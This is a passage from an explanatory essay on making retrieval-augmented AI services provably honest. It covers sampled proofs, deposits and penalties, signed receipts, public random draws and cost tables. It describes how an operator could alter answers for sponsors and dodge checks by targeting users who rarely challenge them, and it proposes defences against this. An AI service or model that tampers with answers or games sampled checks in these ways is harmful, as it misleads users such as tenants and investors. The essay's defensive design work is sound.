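With 300 checks on a million answers, p is 0.03%. If cutting a search short saves a tenth of a cent, a penalty of $4 is enough to make it unprofitable. If a sponsor pays $5 for each customer who sees its brochure, the penalty has to exceed about $16,700. Raising p to 1% lowers that threshold to $500.

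Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, give nearly the same condition for a system their company, Eigen Labs, developed. Operators put down a deposit and lose it if independent verifiers rerun the model and get a different reply. But an operator can't lose more than its deposit. If p is 0.03%, a $50,000 deposit deters only gains below $15 per answer, so a sponsor can still buy altered answers for $20 each.

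The checkers also need a reason to keep checking. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) cites a finding that in most existing decentralised systems, the best strategy for each participant is to cheat some of the time. One possible reason is that checking costs money and finds nothing while everyone is honest, so people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. The paper claims that its sampling protocol makes honesty the only stable outcome, under certain assumptions. Alves and colleagues suggest using part of the service's fees to reward random checks.

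None of this compensates the tenant. In EigenAI, the challenger and the verifiers share part of the lost deposit, and the network destroys the rest or keeps it in its treasury. The correct reply replaces the false one, but she may already have paid the higher rent.

### Getting round the checks

An operator that can guess which users will check their answers can target those who rarely do, and so face a lower p than the average. Suppose lawyers challenge 5% of their answers and tenants challenge one in 10,000. The operator can give every lawyer honest answers and alter only the tenants' answers.

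The remedy is to choose the checks after the answers are fixed. In IMMACULATE, the auditor poses as an ordinary user. It identifies itself only after the server has sent a reply and a commitment to the data needed to check it. *VeriLLM* draws its samples with publicly checkable randomness after all the commitments are in, and gives checking tasks the same format as ordinary ones. A RAG service could combine these ideas in a daily draw:

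1. The operator signs a receipt for each answer, covering the question, the passages, the answer and the root of the snapshot. It puts a hash of the receipt in a public log, and the customer's software confirms that the hash is there.
2. At midnight, a public source produces a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. Anyone can combine that number with each logged hash to see which 1% of answers the draw has selected.
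4. The operator has 24 hours to prove those answers. A missing proof counts as a failed one.

The draw gives answers to tenants and lawyers the same 1% chance of being checked. The customer's software can verify the proof, but if she has deleted the app, an auditor has to verify it and learns what she asked.

With this draw, the chance of detection depends on how many answers the operator alters, not on their share of the total. If it alters all 100 answers about the fund, it has a 63% chance of being caught on the first day. If it alters one answer a month for a very rich customer, it has only an 11% chance of being caught in a year.

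Those few answers may be the most profitable to tamper with. If steering a $2 million investment earns the operator a $20,000 commission, and 1% of answers are checked at random, only a penalty above $2 million deters it. Hiding the question protects such customers only during the search, so letting them demand a proof of any answer before they act on it is safer. Alves and colleagues argue that verification matters most when a reply triggers an irreversible action, such as a trade, yet their system treats replies as provisional until a period for challenges ends. Software that buys shares automatically can't undo the purchase after a successful challenge, but it could wait a few seconds for a search proof. For decisions of this kind, checking a sample can't replace checking every answer.

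The 24-hour deadline deals with most refusals to produce a proof, but an honest operator can also miss it when its servers crash. If crashes lost one proof in 1,000, ten of the 10,000 selected answers would fail on a normal day, and a contract that allowed ten failures would let the operator hide an altered answer among them. The contract should extend the deadline instead, because an honest operator that has kept the snapshot can still produce the proof a day later, and extra time doesn't help an operator that altered the answer.

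Without a signature, the operator can deny having given the answer, and a screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. The customer's software should therefore reject any answer without a valid receipt. The signature also protects the operator from customers who invent answers. The signature has to cover the snapshot, because otherwise an operator that publishes a new snapshot every day could search a year of them for one that justifies the disputed result.

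EigenAI makes it harder for the operator to withhold evidence. The operator immediately publishes each question and reply in encrypted form, and the verifiers can decrypt them inside protected hardware and rerun the model without the operator's help. The record can include a hash of any outside documents used in the prompt, so that later changes to them can be detected. For RAG, the rerun would show that the model answered from those documents, but not that an honest search would have returned them.

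Receipts could also help customers whose answers the draw didn't select. A contract could require the operator, after one failed proof, to prove all its answers from the previous month and notify everyone whose answer failed. The tenant would then learn, though late, that her answer had failed.

### What full and partial checking would cost

The table gives estimated daily costs for a service with one million questions a day. The server costs are based on an assumed rent of about 6 cents per core per hour, or $6 an hour for a 96-core server like the one used for Atlas and $16 for a 256-core server like V3DB's. The figure for the model's answer uses Solberg's own cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof with Sable.

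| What the operator proves | Time per proof | Estimated daily cost, all answers | Estimated daily cost, 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with Atlas, compressed text embeddings | 4.3 s | $7,200 | $72 |
| Search with Atlas, full text embeddings | 13.3 s | $22,000 | $220 |
| Search with V3DB, faster setting | 60 s | $270,000 | $2,700 |
| Search with V3DB, more accurate setting | 126 s | $560,000 | $5,600 |
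| The model's answer with Sable | 92.5 s | $64,000 | $640 |

The estimates leave out storage, idle machines and preparing each new index, which costs the same no matter how many answers the operator proves. Proving every search with Atlas on full embeddings and every answer with Sable would cost about $86,000 a day, or 8.6 cents per question, and would occupy about 154 servers and 1,070 graphics processors. Proving only 1% of them would cost about $860 a day. A patent-search company could probably add 9 cents to the price of a search, but the operator of a free chatbot would struggle to cover that cost.

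Checking only a sample of replies can still take a lot of computing time. In tests by Guo and colleagues, checking one reply inside protected hardware on an ordinary processor took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it on graphics processors. At that rate, 3,000 checks take as long as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million replies, which is more than this service produces in a day. For a provider that generates a billion replies a day, the same 3,000 checks add only 0.1% to 0.3% to the computing time. Recording the data needed for possible checks slowed the models by 1% or less.

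Protected hardware can cover every answer with a few percent more computing. This would settle whether to check every answer or only some, if customers could trust the machine's owner not to open it. A service could also use attestation for every answer and require search proofs for a random 1%. An operator that forged its attestation reports would then still risk failing one of the randomly selected checks.

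Voluntary challenges need a limit, because the operator, not the challenger, has to compute the proof. A competitor that challenged 10,000 Atlas searches would tie up a server for 37 hours. A small fee for each challenge, refunded if the operator fails to produce a valid proof, would discourage this.

### Who would check, and why an operator would agree

The customer's device can check the answers, since Avramov and colleagues verified most of their search proofs in less than a tenth of a second, although on a powerful server. Few people will press a button marked "challenge", so the software has to take part in the draw by default. A web browser could do this for every service a person uses and keep the receipts in one place. But Google makes both a browser and AI Overviews, so its browser would be checking its own service.

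A business customer has more bargaining power. A law firm that buys 20,000 searches a month could check 300 of them and have a 95% chance of noticing if the operator altered 1%. These checks would cover only the firm's own answers, so the operator could still mislead tenants. A regulator could protect people who will never check anything, but it would need the power to require receipts and proofs, and the EU and US rules described earlier don't require them.

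Contracts are the most likely way to get operators to accept checks. Qiu and colleagues expect disputes in patents, finance and law, where customers pay well and one result can decide a case. Such a customer could demand proofs for a 1% draw of answers, with a 24-hour deadline and a $50,000 penalty for each failed proof. This would deter cheating that gains the operator up to $500 per answer. An honest operator might accept these terms, since it would expect to pay no penalties and wouldn't have to show anyone its collection.

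Competition could have the same effect, because an operator that alters answers can't afford to offer these terms. That works only if customers understand the offer and will pay for it. Users of free services have little bargaining power, so the law would probably have to require the checks.

### Few deployments, and the evidence that is missing

No RAG service is publicly known to offer its customers proofs of its searches, whether for every answer or for a sample. V3DB, Atlas and IMMACULATE are research prototypes. Developers can use EigenAI's interface in place of OpenAI's, but EigenAI checks the model and not the search. In its developers' tests, 10,000 runs on one type of graphics processor gave identical results. These results support checking answers by rerunning the model, but they don't show how often anyone would challenge an answer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is in public use,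 but it relies on attestation for every request and doesn't search an operator's documents.

The most useful evidence would come from a service that ran a public draw for a year and reported every failed or late proof. Researchers could learn more quickly from a trial in which one team secretly alters a RAG service's answers and earns money for each one, while another team runs the checks. The researchers would count how many customers received altered answers before the first failed proof. A 1% draw would be enough if the attackers could make money only by altering thousands of answers, but if they made most of it from a dozen, customers would need a proof for every high-stakes answer. Cheaper proofs could settle the question sooner, because at a hundredth of a cent per answer there would be little reason to check only some.
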